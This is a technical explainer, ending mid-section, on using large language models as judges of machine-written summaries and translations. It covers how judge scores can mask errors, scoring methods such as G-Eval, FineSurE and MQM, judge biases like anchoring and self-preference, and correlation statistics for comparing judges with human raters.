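# Large language models as judges of generated text: the errors they miss and how they compare with human raters

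## What is an LLM judge, and what does it mean for a score to mask an error?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. An LLM judge is an LLM used to assess the quality of a text, usually one that another model wrote. Developers rely on these assessments because software now writes far more summaries, answers and reports than people have time to assess.

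Suppose a product team meets about an app whose payment tests keep failing. Anna, who runs the project, decides to move the launch from 3 March to 14 April, over the objections of Ben, from marketing. A model then writes this summary: "The team reviewed the payment tests, which are still failing. After a discussion of the delay, Ben decided to move the launch to 14 April." The summary reads well, but it attributes Anna's decision to Ben. An LLM judge gives it 9 out of 10. Someone who sees only that score has no reason to check the transcript, where they would find the error.

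### What a judge receives and returns

In *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure as giving a model the material under evaluation, $x$, and a context, $C$, from which it generates an evaluation. Here $x$ is the summary, and $C$ is the rest of the prompt: the instructions, the criteria, the rating scale and, if the judge is to check facts, the meeting transcript. The evaluation can be a score, a choice, a label or a sentence, and is often a score with a written explanation. The procedure does not require the model to count mistakes, and the model generates the "9" as it does any other word, by continuing the text before it.

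*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three set-ups. In single-text scoring, the judge sees one text and gives it an absolute mark. Gu and colleagues reprint a typical prompt for rating a news summary from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on each of four dimensions. A short ordered scale like this is called a Likert scale. A holistic score, such as the 9 above, is a single number the judge gives to a whole text or quality without first listing the errors. Zheng and colleagues warn that absolute marks may shift when the judge model changes and can fail to distinguish two texts that differ only slightly.

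In pairwise comparison the judge sees two texts and picks the better one, sometimes with a tie allowed. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of competitors, unless each competitor is compared only with a fixed opponent. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a ranking in which GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, compared each chatbot's answers to 350 prompts with the answers of one older model, GPT-3.5. It judged every pair twice, with the order swapped, because judges tend to favour an answer for its position. A pairwise verdict also doesn't show how good either text is, since both summaries may wrongly credit Ben with the decision and one of them still wins. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) extends the format to longer lists, for which the judge returns a ranking or a selection.

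In reference-guided scoring, the judge also receives a reference, a text that the evaluators treat as correct. Zheng and colleagues tested this on ten maths questions, giving GPT-4 pairs of answers in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer as right in 14 of 20 cases without a reference solution and in 3 of 20 with one. The sample is tiny and the model is from 2023. The wrong answers themselves seem to have misled GPT-4, because the researchers found an elementary problem that it could solve when asked separately but misjudged when shown the wrong answers.

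The reference for a meeting summary is usually another, human-written summary of the same meeting, not the transcript. The transcript gives a judge the information it needs to identify who made the decision, but a reference summary that leaves out Anna's name does not.

Leaderboards like the Arena ranking are one use of judges. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) discusses regression tests alongside leaderboards. In these tests, developers repeat an evaluation after every change to check that nothing has broken. The paper lists model judges, automated benchmarks and human raters as the three main methods of evaluation. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (Rudd, Andrews and Tully, 2025) describes how LLM judges, which it calls "autoraters", compare responses side by side in product testing, as in an A/B test.

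Judges also supply the reward in training. In the experiments of *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a model writes several responses to the same query, a judge scores them, and training favours the responses that scored above the rest. If all of them get the same score, the model learns nothing from that query. So if a judge gives a response the same score whether or not it misattributes a decision, training does not discourage that error, and if the judge scores the faulty version higher, training reinforces it.

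### What judges replace

Human rating remains the standard for testing an LLM judge, and it is slow. In *Is my Meeting Summary Good?*, Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp (2024) had graduate students mark the errors in 170 machine-written summaries of meetings whose transcripts were about 9,000 words long. Three people read each summary, taking 37 minutes each on average, for a total of more than 300 hours. The researchers concede that the resulting data set might seem small.

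Before LLM judges, the cheap way to score machine-written text was to use a formula that compares it with a reference. For summaries, the usual formula is ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in *ROUGE* (2004). It counts the words, or short runs of words, that a machine summary shares with a human-written reference. The simplest version, ROUGE-1 recall, is the share of the reference's words that appear in the machine summary.

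If the reference is "Anna decided to move the launch to 14 April", the false sentence "Ben decided to move the launch to 14 April" contains eight of its nine words and scores 0.89, while the true sentence "Anna postponed the release by six weeks" contains two and scores 0.22. Rudd and colleagues make the same point with a summary that says Apollo 11 landed on Mars, which would outscore a correct paraphrase that has "moon rocks" where the reference has "lunar samples". Length also distorts the score. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that ROUGE's most frequent error in question answering was giving low scores to correct but wordy answers, such as a full sentence about *Pride and Prejudice* where the reference was "1813".

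Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, set out to cure the trouble with paraphrase. BERTScore replaces each token (a word or a piece of one) with a vector, a list of numbers that a language model called BERT computes from the token and its context, so that words with similar uses get similar vectors. It then pairs every token of the reference with the most similar token of the candidate text and averages the similarities:

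$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ \max_{1 \le j \le n}\ \cos(r_i, c_j)$$

Here $r_1, \dots, r_m$ are the vectors of the reference's tokens, $c_1, \dots, c_n$ are those of the candidate's, and $\cos$ is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which equals 1 when they point the same way. This formula gives recall. Precision is the same calculation with the candidate and reference swapped, and the usual score combines the two.

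A fluent false sentence can score high because the score is an average over words. In the Ben sentence, eight of the nine words have a nearly identical match, so even if "Anna" and "Ben" matched at only 0.5, $R$ would still be about 0.94.

How often BERTScore misses an error depends on the kind of word involved. On a small set of German–English translations, Hanna and Bojar's *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore* (2021) found that it ranked a correct translation above a faulty one in 75.5% of cases, against 36.2% for BLEU, a word-overlap metric for translation. BERTScore's figure was 85.7% for names and terminology but 42.9% for function words such as "to" and "by". It therefore improves on BLEU but is weakest where a small word carries the meaning. *Arabic Financial NLP* (2026) raises a similar concern about financial summaries, where a changed number or negation can matter a great deal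 even though the surrounding wording barely changes.

Even with better vectors, both metrics would compare the summary only with a reference, never with the transcript. The main argument for using an LLM judge is that it can read the transcript and check each claim in the summary against it. It may not do so, and El Filali and Bedar point out that this kind of evaluation inherits the judge model's biases and failure modes.

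### Error masking

In *What's under the hood*, Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues (2024) use "masking" for two kinds of behaviour in a score. In the first, indifference, the score is the same as it would have been without the error. In the second, reward, the score rises because of the error. Suppose the judge also reads a corrected summary, with Anna's name in place of Ben's. If it gives that version a 9 as well, the mistake did not affect the score. If it gives the corrected version an 8, the mistake raised the score by a point. Reward can have an ordinary cause, such as an invented figure that makes a summary look more precise.

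*What's under the hood* defines masking by the correlation, across many summaries, between the scores and the presence of an error. A correlation near zero counts as indifference, and a positive one counts as reward. By that measure, about a third of the pairings of an older metric with an error type showed masking. However, a correlation cannot prove that the error itself changed the score, since summaries with invented details may also be longer or cover more of the meeting. A planted error, which researchers insert into an otherwise unchanged text, isolates the effect better.

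The 9 for the Ben summary could have more than one cause, and the remedy depends on the cause, so three failures need separate names.

A *missed error* does not appear anywhere in the judge's output. The judge may not have been given the transcript, or may have had it but not compared the names. Small faults in a mostly sound text seem especially easy to miss. In *Judging the Judges* (2024), models that graded answers to questions were better at detecting completely incorrect answers than partly incorrect ones, and they tended to give a positive verdict when unsure.

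An *unpenalised error* is one that the judge mentions in its comments but doesn't lower the score for. For example, the judge notes that the text credits Ben with a decision Anna made, but still gives it a 9. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* measures something close to this, "critique-verdict consistency", which is the agreement between a judge's written criticism and its verdict.

An *under-penalised error* lowers the score, but by too little. The judge takes off one point where people who know that Ben fought the delay would take off five. This is not strictly masking, because the score falls, but an 8 gives someone deciding whether to trust the summary hardly more warning than a 9. *Is my Meeting Summary Good?* (Kirstein et al.) similarly distinguishes the older metrics' failure to detect errors from their insensitivity to an error's impact.

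A score alone doesn't show whether the judge missed an error or noticed it but didn't penalise it. Telling these apart requires the judge's explanation. Because the explanation is also generated text, its failure to mention an error is good evidence that the judge missed it, but not proof. Recognising an under-penalised error also requires an independent assessment of its severity, which in practice means a human rating.

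### The errors a summary can contain

All of this depends on a list of what counts as an error. The list below follows the eight definitions in *Is my Meeting Summary Good?*, which calls repetition "redundancy" and wrong reference "coreference". The examples all come from the invented meeting about the app.

| Error type | What is wrong with the summary | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | It leaves out an important decision, action or topic, or mentions it without the detail that matters | "The team discussed the payment tests." (Nothing about the new launch date) |
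| Repetition | It gives the same information again to no purpose | "The launch moves to 14 April. The new launch date is 14 April." |
| Incoherence | Its parts do not follow from one another | "The payment tests are failing, and therefore Ben works in marketing." |
| Wrong reference | It credits a statement or action to the wrong person, or leaves unclear who is meant | "Ben decided to move the launch." |
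| Hallucination | It misrepresents the transcript or adds something that is not there | "The delay will cost €40,000." (Nobody mentioned a sum) |
| Language | Its wording is ungrammatical, ambiguous or unsuitable | "The launch have move to April." |
| Structure | It puts events in the wrong order or place | "Anna set the new date, and the team then reviewed the payment tests." |
| Irrelevance | It includes matter that has little to do with the meeting's purpose | "Ben's train was late." |

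The list of error types varies between papers. *What's under the hood* has incorrect reasoning instead of this list's irrelevance, and defines it as conclusions that the discussion does not support. The types also overlap. The sentence about Ben is a wrong reference, but it also misrepresents what happened in the meeting, which is part of the definition of a hallucination, so two careful raters could reasonably classify it differently.

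*Arabic Financial NLP* distinguishes between truth and faithfulness to the source. A statement can be true according to some other document and still be a hallucination if the document being summarized doesn't support it. If the finance department later works out that the delay will cost exactly €40,000, the sentence in the table becomes true, but it is still a hallucination in a summary of that meeting.

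## How does a judge turn the errors in a text into a score?

Scoring methods differ in how much the judge must write down before the text gets a score. In some, the judge only rates the whole summary. In others, the judge assesses every sentence, or lists errors from which a program calculates the score. The more detailed the record, the easier it is to trace a score back to a particular mistake, such as crediting Ben with Anna's decision.

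### One rating for the whole text

Researchers often compare new judges with G-Eval (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), a holistic method. Its first prompt describes the task and defines one quality, such as coherence, on a scale from 1 to 5. The model uses this prompt to write its own evaluation steps. To judge a summary's coherence, it wrote three steps: identify the article's main topic and key points, compare the summary with them, and assign a score. The final prompt combines the task description, the definition and these steps with the article and the summary, and ends with a form that has one blank for the rating.

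The steps include comparing the summary with its source. But the form requires only the number, so the output doesn't show whether the judge made the comparison.

Liu and colleagues noticed two problems with taking the number as the model writes it. On some tasks one rating dominated, such as a 3 on a scale of 5. The models also kept to whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, so many summaries tied. G-Eval gets round this by using the probabilities behind the rating. Before a language model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next, including each possible rating. G-Eval multiplies every rating $s_i$ by its probability $p(s_i)$ and adds up the results:

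$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i) \times s_i$$

Suppose the judge gives the Ben summary a 3 with probability 0.1, a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.3. The weighted score is 0.1 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.2. For the corrected summary, which names Anna, the probabilities might be 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, which give 4.3. The most likely rating is 4 for both summaries, so using that rating as the score would hide the error. The weighted score is a tenth of a point lower for the summary with the error, but a reader who sees only the 4.2 would have no reason to suspect a false statement.

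GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so the researchers had it rate each summary 20 times, with a setting that let the ratings vary, and used the frequency of each rating instead. Two 3s, twelve 4s and six 5s would again give a score of 4.2.

G-Eval was tested on SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings. With GPT-4 as the judge, its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.514 with the human ratings, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was 0.502 with plain whole-number ratings instead of weighted ones, and 0.500 without the generated steps, so each refinement added very little. Weighting helped the weaker GPT-3.5 more, raising the correlation from 0.346 to 0.401.

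### Checking sentences and facts

*FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single rating with many small judgments. Its judge has two tasks. In fact checking, it compares the summary with the source and puts each summary sentence into one of nine categories (no error, seven named types of factual error, and "other"), with a brief reason. In key-fact alignment, it receives a list of key facts, each a short sentence with one piece of information, and decides which of them the summary contains and in which sentences. Ideally people write the list, but a model can extract it.

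A program then calculates three percentages:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{sentences without a factual error}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{key facts found in the summary}}{\text{all key facts}}$$

$$\text{conciseness} = \frac{\text{sentences that contain a key fact}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

Take this summary of the product meeting:

> The team reviewed the payment tests. The tests are still failing. Ben decided to move the launch. The new date of the launch is the date of 14 April.

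The third sentence is false and the fourth is clumsy but true, so faithfulness is 3/4, or 75%. Suppose there are five key facts: the tests are failing, Anna decided on the delay, the old date was 3 March, the new date is 14 April, and Ben objected. The summary contains the failing tests and the new date, so completeness is 2/5, or 40%. Two of the four sentences contain those facts, so conciseness is 50%. Only completeness reflects the omission of Ben's objection, which a judge that examined only the summary's sentences would have no reason to look for.

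With GPT-4-turbo as the judge, FineSurE reached a balanced accuracy of 86.4% in deciding whether a sentence contained a factual error. The test set, FRANK, consists of 2,246 news summaries in which people had labelled the errors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty sentences that the judge flags and the share of correct sentences that it passes. A judge that passed every sentence would get 50%, however rare errors were. FineSurE reached 91.8% with the newer GPT-4o and 92.0% with Llama 3 70B, a model anyone can download.

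Naming the type of error was much harder than detecting an error. Averaged over the seven types, GPT-4-turbo chose the right one in 42.2% of cases, compared with 14.3% for guessing. It did best on entity errors, such as naming Ben where the source has Anna, which it labeled correctly in 63.7% of cases. A developer can therefore trust FineSurE's error flags more than its error labels.

The extra detail did not improve the overall faithfulness score. FineSurE's summary-level correlation with human scores was 0.833, and G-Eval's was 0.841. FineSurE did better on completeness, with a correlation of 0.688 against G-Eval's 0.314. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because G-Eval has no completeness rating and the researchers used its coherence rating instead. But FineSurE also did better than versions of G-Eval that they had adapted to the task and supplied with key facts. FineSurE's completeness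 correlation fell to 0.571 when a model, not a person, wrote the key facts. Much of the benefit seems to come from telling the judge what a good summary should contain.

### Marking errors and adding penalties

FineSurE counts every false sentence equally, whether it names the wrong decision-maker or gets a minor detail wrong. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework for assessing translations, accounts for severity. The rater highlights each error and labels it with a category and a severity, and a formula then adds up the penalties to produce the overall score.

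Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators apply MQM to the output of leading translation systems. They set these weights:

| Error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Major: an actual mistake in translation or grammar | 5 |
| Minor: a smaller imperfection | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Neutral: a purely subjective objection | 0 |
| Non-translation: a segment too garbled to analyse | 25 |

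Raters marked at most five errors in a segment, which is usually a sentence, so segment scores run from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst).

Freitag and colleagues fixed the minor penalty at 1, tried major penalties from 1 to 10, and settled on 5 because it gave the best balance between a stable ranking of the translation systems and the ability to tell them apart. The weights therefore don't measure how much an error harms a reader. They also left out the "critical" severity that many MQM schemes include, because they expected raters to disagree about where major ends and critical begins. *GEMBA-MQM* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023), which adapts the method for an LLM judge, includes critical errors and uses weights of 25, 5 and 1 for critical, major and minor errors.

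Applied to the four-sentence summary, the 2021 weights charge 5 points for crediting Ben with the decision and 1 for the clumsy last sentence, a total of 6. If the rater treats the false attribution as critical, the total is 26. Now suppose the summary covers a longer meeting and has 16 more sentences, all correct:

| Version of the summary | Share of correct sentences | Penalty if the error about Ben is major | Penalty if it is critical |
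|---|---|---|---|
| 4 sentences, with the error | 75% | 6 | 26 |
| 4 sentences, error corrected | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 20 sentences, with the error | 95% | 6 | 26 |
| 20 sentences, error corrected | 100% | 1 | 1 |

The error lowers the faithfulness score by 25 percentage points in the short version but only 5 in the long one, although a reader of either would be equally wrong about who made the decision. The error adds the same penalty at both lengths, unless the total is divided by the length. Translation researchers average segment scores to compare systems, and averaging over 20 sentences would reduce the 5-point penalty to 0.25. An undivided total has a drawback too, because long texts collect more small penalties, and five trivial faults add as much to the total as one major error.

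The protection also depends on the rater choosing the right severity. The prompt in *GEMBA-MQM* defines critical errors as those that "inhibit comprehension of the text", major errors as those that disrupt its flow, and minor errors as those that do neither. The sentence "Ben decided to move the launch" is clear and reads smoothly, so a judge that applied these definitions literally would call its error minor and deduct 1 point instead of 25. Anyone who uses the method for summaries needs to define severity by how badly an error would mislead the reader.

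Some evidence from human raters suggests that MQM is more accurate than quick overall scores, but much of the improvement may come from hiring professional translators, and less from listing errors. In an earlier evaluation, researchers and translators scored English–German translations from 0 to 100, and one of three human translations came last of ten. Under MQM it came third, behind the other two. But the human translations also took the top three places when Freitag and colleagues asked professional translators for a simple rating from 0 to 6.

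LLM versions of MQM follow the same procedure. Kocmi and Federmann show GPT-4 three worked examples and then ask it to mark and classify the errors in a translation. Because the examples stay the same, the method works for any pair of languages. *The Devil is in the Errors* (Fernandes, Deutsch and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar technique, AutoMQM, for Google's PaLM-2 models. The model lists the errors and a program calculates the score, so every listed error lowers the score unless its severity carries no penalty. This rules out the unpenalised errors described in section 1.

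The larger PaLM-2 model's scores agreed more closely with human scores when it listed errors than when it gave a number directly. The correlation over individual segments rose from 0.401 to 0.432 for English–German and from 0.349 to 0.442 for Chinese–English. The smaller model improved on one language pair and got worse on the other.

Omissions have to be recorded differently from other errors because there is no text to highlight. A version of the GEMBA-MQM prompt in *Same evaluation, more tokens* (2025) requires an explanation of each error, and one of its examples records a missing phrase as an empty span with a note on what the translation left out.

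### What distorts the number

A judge's score also depends on factors unrelated to errors. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for such factors. They used SummEval, which has expert ratings of 16 summaries for each of 100 news articles, and generated more than 560,000 outputs.

One influence is how predictable the wording is. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text of $N$ tokens is to a language model:

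$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})\right)$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gives to each token $w_t$ after reading the tokens before it. A perplexity of 6 means that the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. Stureborg and colleagues grouped the summaries by rating and calculated the average perplexity of each group. Summaries that GPT-4 rated 2 for coherence averaged 8.15, and those it rated 5 averaged 5.34. Summaries that the experts rated 2 averaged 6.80, and those they rated 5 averaged 6.36.

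Predictable writing may simply be clearer, and the experts also showed a weak preference for it, but GPT-4's preference was much stronger. The gap between GPT-4 and the experts was smaller for consistency, meaning factual agreement with the article. As the consistency rating rose from 2 to 5, perplexity fell from 7.61 to 6.06 for GPT-4 and from 7.42 to 6.43 for the experts.

Another of their experiments suggests that a factual score can depend partly on such surface features. When they asked GPT-3.5 for the ratings without giving it the article, the correlation between its consistency ratings and the experts' fell from 0.250 to 0.167 but stayed above zero, even though it had nothing to check the facts against.

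*Who Judges Matters* (2026) links familiarity to a judge's preference for text from related models. Responses from the judge's own model family had an average log-probability per token of −0.69 (a perplexity of about 2), compared with −1.38 (about 4) for responses from other families. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated preference for same-family text by 61%. The researchers caution that this does not prove that familiarity causes the preference, since a text can be both more predictable and better.

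Familiarity probably does not fully explain why judges favour their own output. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares texts that were all highly predictable to the judge. The judges still favoured their own, clearly on coding tasks (a ratio of 1.48, where 1 means no preference) and barely on health questions (1.03).

#### Unused parts of the scale

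When Stureborg and colleagues asked models for ratings from 1 to 100, most of the ratings fell between 70 and 100. Almost none were below 60, and 90 and 95 were far more common than numbers like 92. Fernandes and colleagues found a similar pattern with PaLM models, which nearly always gave one of a few scores, such as 0, 50, 90 or 95, on a scale from 0 to 100. One model never gave a 79 until the researchers added a single example with that score to the prompt, after which 79 became its most common score. Scores that a program calculated from listed errors varied much more, and their spread was closer to that of the human scores.

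Scoring patterns like these can hide errors. If a judge gives only 90 or 95, a mistake lowers the score by five points or not at all. If it hardly ever scores below 70, even a summary that gets the main decision wrong will get a respectable score.

Newer models also favour particular scores. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested five judges on answers to a wide range of instructions, with scores from 1 to 5. DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of the answers a 5, while GPT-4o favoured 4. Listing the descriptions of the scores from 5 down to 1, instead of from 1 up to 5, changed 24% of GPT-4o's scores on one benchmark and 46% of those from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. The changes were usually small, and GPT-4o's agreement with human raters improved slightly, but a pass mark of 4 would still let different answers through depending on the order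 of the descriptions. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) instead reports scores bunched towards the middle of the scale in a clinical task, where the extreme cases matter most.

Changing the scale helps, but the evidence conflicts on which scale is best. Stureborg and colleagues found that whole numbers from 1 to 10 worked better than 1 to 5, with an average correlation of 0.428 compared with 0.339. Averaging ten ratings, much as G-Eval does, raised the five-point scale's correlation to 0.397 but lowered the ten-point scale's to 0.389. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) instead found the best agreement with people on a scale from 0 to 5.

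#### Anchoring on earlier ratings

Anchoring is the tendency of a judgment to drift towards an earlier number. Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 rate four qualities of a summary in a single answer, starting with coherence and then consistency (factual accuracy). The correlation between these two ratings was 0.979 for GPT-4 and 0.315 for the human experts. In effect, GPT-4 gave the same rating twice, so a well-organised summary containing a false statement would also get a high mark for consistency.

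The correlation alone does not show that the order had an effect, because the model may not separate the two qualities. A test with GPT-3.5 did find a modest effect of order. Its coherence ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.400 when coherence came first and 0.368 when it came last. The researchers recommend asking for a rating of one quality at a time.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tests anchoring more directly and on newer models. Eight judges repeatedly scored the same 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt also said that the text was a revision and gave a score for an earlier attempt. The researchers drew that score at random from below 4, so it contained no information about the text. Seven of the eight judges then gave lower scores. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and only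 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. Scores for the five summaries among the texts fell by an average of 0.32 points across the judges. With a pass mark of 4, Claude's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. The experiment shows that anchoring persisted in models newer than GPT-4, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 may behave differently.

Whether the prompt included an earlier score seemed to matter more than what that score was. On one creative-writing text, GPT-4.1 gave a 5 with probability 0.93 when the prompt had no earlier score, but almost never when it had one, whether 1.0 or 3.9. The earlier score was added along with other details, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

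Warning the judge to ignore the earlier score did not reliably help. The score GPT-4.1 gave one summary fell by 0.43 points without a warning, by 0.46 with one, and by 0.63 when the prompt required a step-by-step analysis. In a separate task of classifying marketing messages, the same warning did prevent accuracy from falling on average. Leaving old scores out of the prompt is safer where the workflow allows it.

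### False alarms and cost

Asking a judge to list errors also makes it more likely to report errors that aren't there. An early version of the GEMBA-MQM prompt had a category for "locale convention", which covers local formats for dates, currencies and the like. GPT-3.5 put 32% of the errors it reported in this category. It flagged "Admission to the monument is 16.50 Euros", possibly because the Czech Republic doesn't use the euro, although the sentence was a correct translation from Czech. When Kocmi and Federmann removed the category, about half of these errors moved to other categories and the rest disappeared.

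On English–German translations, the larger PaLM-2 model using AutoMQM marked 63% of the words in major errors, compared with 25% for a specialised error-detection model. But only 17.5% of the words it marked were in errors that a human rater had marked, compared with 27% for the specialised model. The PaLM-2 model highlighted about five words at a time where people highlighted two, so it often marked correct words next to a real error. Human raters are an imperfect standard too, because they disagree with each other. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports agreement between pairs of MQM raters of about 0.58 for English–German and 0.41 for Chinese–English, where 1 is perfect.

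When errors are rare, even an accurate judge's flags can be mostly false alarms. Suppose FineSurE's 86.4% applies equally to faulty and correct sentences, and the 20-sentence summary contains one false statement. The judge will probably flag it, but it will also flag, on average, 2.6 of the 19 correct sentences, so about three flags in four will be wrong. With a penalty of 5 for each flag, the false alarms would subtract 13 points and the real error only 5. A fixed penalty keeps a long text from diluting a grave mistake, but it also counts every false alarm in full. A person can check the flagged sentences against the transcript and discard the false alarms, but a program that uses only the total penalty cannot.

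Finer methods usually also need more calls to the model. A plain holistic rating takes one call. FineSurE takes two, one for each task, plus a third if a model has to extract the key facts. GEMBA-MQM takes one per segment, or 20 for a 20-sentence text. MESA, a judge for meeting summaries (described in a later section), works through the error types with a three-step method and combines the results in a weighted average. But holistic scoring is no longer cheaper when it relies on repeated sampling, because 20 ratings for each of SummEval's four qualities come to 80 outputs per summary.

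## How is agreement between a judge and human raters calculated?

To test a judge, researchers have it and human raters assess the same texts, then calculate how closely their assessments match. They can use many statistics, which reveal different faults, so a judge can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a correlation shows whether the judge's scores rise and fall with the human scores, but not whether the judge's scores are too high.

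### Scores and the presence of an error

Section 1 described a definition of masking that relies on the correlation between a judge's scores and the presence of an error. An error is either present or absent, while a score can take many values. The usual statistic for such a pair is the point-biserial correlation:

$$r_{pb} = \frac{M_1 - M_0}{s}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

Here $M_1$ is the average score of texts with the error, $M_0$ is the average score of texts without it, $s$ is the standard deviation of all the scores (roughly, how far they typically are from their average), and $p$ is the share of texts with the error. The result is between −1 and 1, and it is clearly negative for a good judge.

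Suppose a judge gives six summaries the scores 7, 8, 6, 8, 9 and 8, and only the first three contain an error. The flawed summaries average 7 and the clean ones 8.33. The standard deviation of all six scores is 0.94 and $p$ is one half, so the correlation is about −0.71. The correlation would be 0 if both groups had the same average.

The correlation can be 0 even when errors affect the judge's scores. The judge might take two points off one summary for a false decision and add two to another for an impressive invented figure, and the two effects would cancel out.

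The correlation is also closer to 0 when an error is rare. Suppose a judge takes one point off for an error, and its scores otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation is −0.45 if half of the summaries contain the error, but only −0.21 if one in twenty does. Comparing error types by correlation can therefore make a rare type look better hidden from the judge than a common one, even though the judge penalises both equally. The difference between the two averages, $M_1 - M_0$, doesn't depend on how common the error is.

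### Scores and human scores

If people have scored the same texts, researchers can correlate their scores with the judge's. Pearson's correlation measures how close the texts lie to a straight line on a plot of one score against the other:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2\ \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the judge's score for text $i$, $y_i$ is the human score, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages.

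Suppose people give four summaries 2, 4, 5 and 7 out of 10, and the judge gives them 4, 6, 7 and 9. Each of the judge's scores is two points too high, but $r$ is still 1 because the formula subtracts each rater's own average. With a pass mark of 6, people would accept one summary and the judge would accept three. The average difference between the scores therefore also matters to anyone who plans to use a pass mark.

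Pearson's $r$ is also sensitive to extreme values. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) gives an example with made-up, rather noisy scores. After adding one text that both the judge and the human raters score extremely high, $r$ is 0.99, while Kendall's tau, a correlation based on order, is 0.82.

Spearman's correlation replaces each score with its rank and then applies Pearson's formula to the ranks. If there are no ties, this simplifies to

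$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of text $i$ and $n$ is the number of texts. G-Eval's 0.514 in section 2 is a Spearman correlation. Ranks remove the influence of extreme scores, but they also remove all information about distance. If people score three summaries 9, 5 and 1 and the judge gives them 9.0, 8.9 and 8.8, $\rho$ is 1, although the judge has barely penalised the worst one.

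Kendall's tau works with pairs of texts. A pair is concordant if the judge and the people put it in the same order, and discordant if they put it in opposite orders. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs, the simplest version is

$$\tau_a = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The denominator is the number of all pairs. A pair in which either side gives both texts the same score counts as neither concordant nor discordant, so $\tau_a$ cannot reach 1 or −1 when there are ties. The version called tau-b adjusts for this:

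$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_j)}}$$

$T_h$ is the number of pairs tied only in the human scores, and $T_j$ is the number tied only in the judge's.

Suppose people rate the severity of the errors in four summaries as 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the judge gives the summaries 8, 8, 7 and 6. Higher severity should mean a lower score, so a perfect judge would get −1. In five of the six pairs, the summary with the more severe errors gets the lower score. In the sixth, the clean summary and the one with the mildest error both get 8. Thus $\tau_a$ is −5/6, or −0.83, while $\tau_b$ is −5/√30, or −0.91. The tie is a case of masking, and $\tau_b$ penalizes it less than $\tau_a$ does.

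### Ties

Ties are common when good systems make few errors. Deutsch and colleagues studied translations that professionals had marked using MQM, the error-based scheme from section 2. For English–German, 53% of the pairs of translations of the same sentence had equal human scores, mostly because neither translation contained an error. Automatic evaluators also vary widely in how often they produce ties. GEMBA, a relative of GEMBA-MQM in which the model only gives a score, gave equal scores to about 70% of the pairs when it used GPT-4. Metric-X, a model trained to output finely graded scores, did so for 0.7%.

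An evaluator gets no credit under Kendall's tau for recognising that two texts are equally good. Deutsch and colleagues illustrate this with six translations that people score 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One evaluator gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which gets only one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which ranks one translation above the other in six pairs that people scored as ties. Their tau-b values are almost equal, at 0.78 and 0.77, and tau-a is higher for the second evaluator (0.60) than for the first (0.47).

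Another problem arises when researchers calculate tau separately for each source sentence and average the results. If an evaluator gives every translation of a sentence the same score, tau is undefined for that sentence, and in practice researchers leave it out of the average. An evaluator can therefore raise its average by giving tied scores on the hard sentences. MaTESe, which scores translations by marking errors, had a higher tau-b than Metric-X (0.281 against 0.270), but its average covered 773 sentences and Metric-X's covered 1,133. On those 773 sentences, Metric-X had the higher tau-b, at 0.296.

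Deutsch and colleagues propose a simpler statistic, pairwise accuracy with credit for ties:

$$\text{acc} = \frac{C + T_{both}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

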